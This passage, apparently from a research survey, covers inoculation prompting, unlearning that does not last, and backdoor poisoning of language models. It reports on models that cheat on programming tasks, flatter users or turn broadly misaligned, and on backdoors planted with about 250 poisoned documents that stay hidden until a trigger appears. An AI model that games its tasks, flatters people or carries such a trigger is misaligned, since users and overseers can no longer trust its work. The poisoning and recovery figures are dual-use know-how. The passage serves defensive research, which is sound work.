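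Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing prompts before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the trait. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the trait and its later success was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts produced the trait, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

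That problem may be common with harmful traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to make models misbehave, possibly because the models refused. Of ten rewordings, the best told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor. Prompts were also weak at producing traits the researchers had chosen for being hard to elicit.

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt they hadn't used in training, "You write insecure code", could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. Their preliminary results also suggest that protection weakens with longer training. The developer also has to know which trait to name, so the method can't prevent a side effect nobody predicted.

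### Changing only the deployed prompt

Telling the finished model not to misbehave is much easier than changing its training. Wichers and colleagues compared this approach with inoculation prompts in all four of their experiments. Every inoculation prompt worked better than such an instruction against cheating in the programming task. Of seven warnings that the user might be wrong, the best reduced sycophancy only slightly. A corrective instruction made little difference to the restaurant reviews and was less effective against toxic replies than four of the five inoculation prompts. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

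In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, too, a system prompt asking for good behaviour had much less effect alone than in combination with the added training text.

A deployed prompt is still useful when a developer needs a quick fix. For example, OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex could take effect immediately, while a change to the data had to wait for further training. Such a fix doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the prompt.

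If the unwanted behaviour comes from the deployed prompt, such as a badly worded instruction or an unnecessary document, changing the prompt removes the cause. Retraining the model to ignore that text would take more work and could change its behaviour on other prompts.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which takes far less computation than pretraining on filtered data. But the model may stop answering questions about a subject without losing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by fine-tuning models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asking about others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level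 before unlearning.

Recovery may not even require relevant data. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) took models treated with two unlearning methods and almost completely restored their earlier performance by training them on unrelated text. Rewording the questions or putting five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Both methods also damaged the models' general abilities.

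A test of unlearning should therefore include reworded questions, examples in the prompt and further fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also warn against testing only on facts that researchers have just taught the model by fine-tuning, because unlearning may look more robust on those facts than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

The same weakness affects attribution studies that use unlearning instead of retraining because it takes less compute. If unlearning a document stops a behaviour, the behaviour may only be suppressed. Unlearning can also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects, which makes the document look more important than it was. Matlin and colleagues recommend using unlearning only to decide which data to test by retraining.

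### A few documents can be enough

Someone who wants to influence a model can also put documents into its training data. In a backdoor attack, these documents train the model to behave differently when its prompt contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

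Previous studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. When the number of documents needed is roughly constant, a larger dataset doesn't give more protection. The largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each, so the 250 poisoned documents made up about one in a million. A filter that catches 90% of them would leave 25. That might be too few to work, but an attacker who expects the filter can plant more.

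Attribution offers little help before anyone has discovered the attack, because it needs an output to trace and the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. Ordinary tests of the finished model, or of a small trial model, will miss the behaviour for the same reason.

Inoculation prompting might protect against an unknown trigger. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. They trained it with a system prompt that described it as malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from causing broad misalignment, even though the system prompt didn't identify the token. But half of the examples were poisoned and the researchers already knew what kind of attack to describe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work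 against a few hundred documents hidden in a pretraining corpus.
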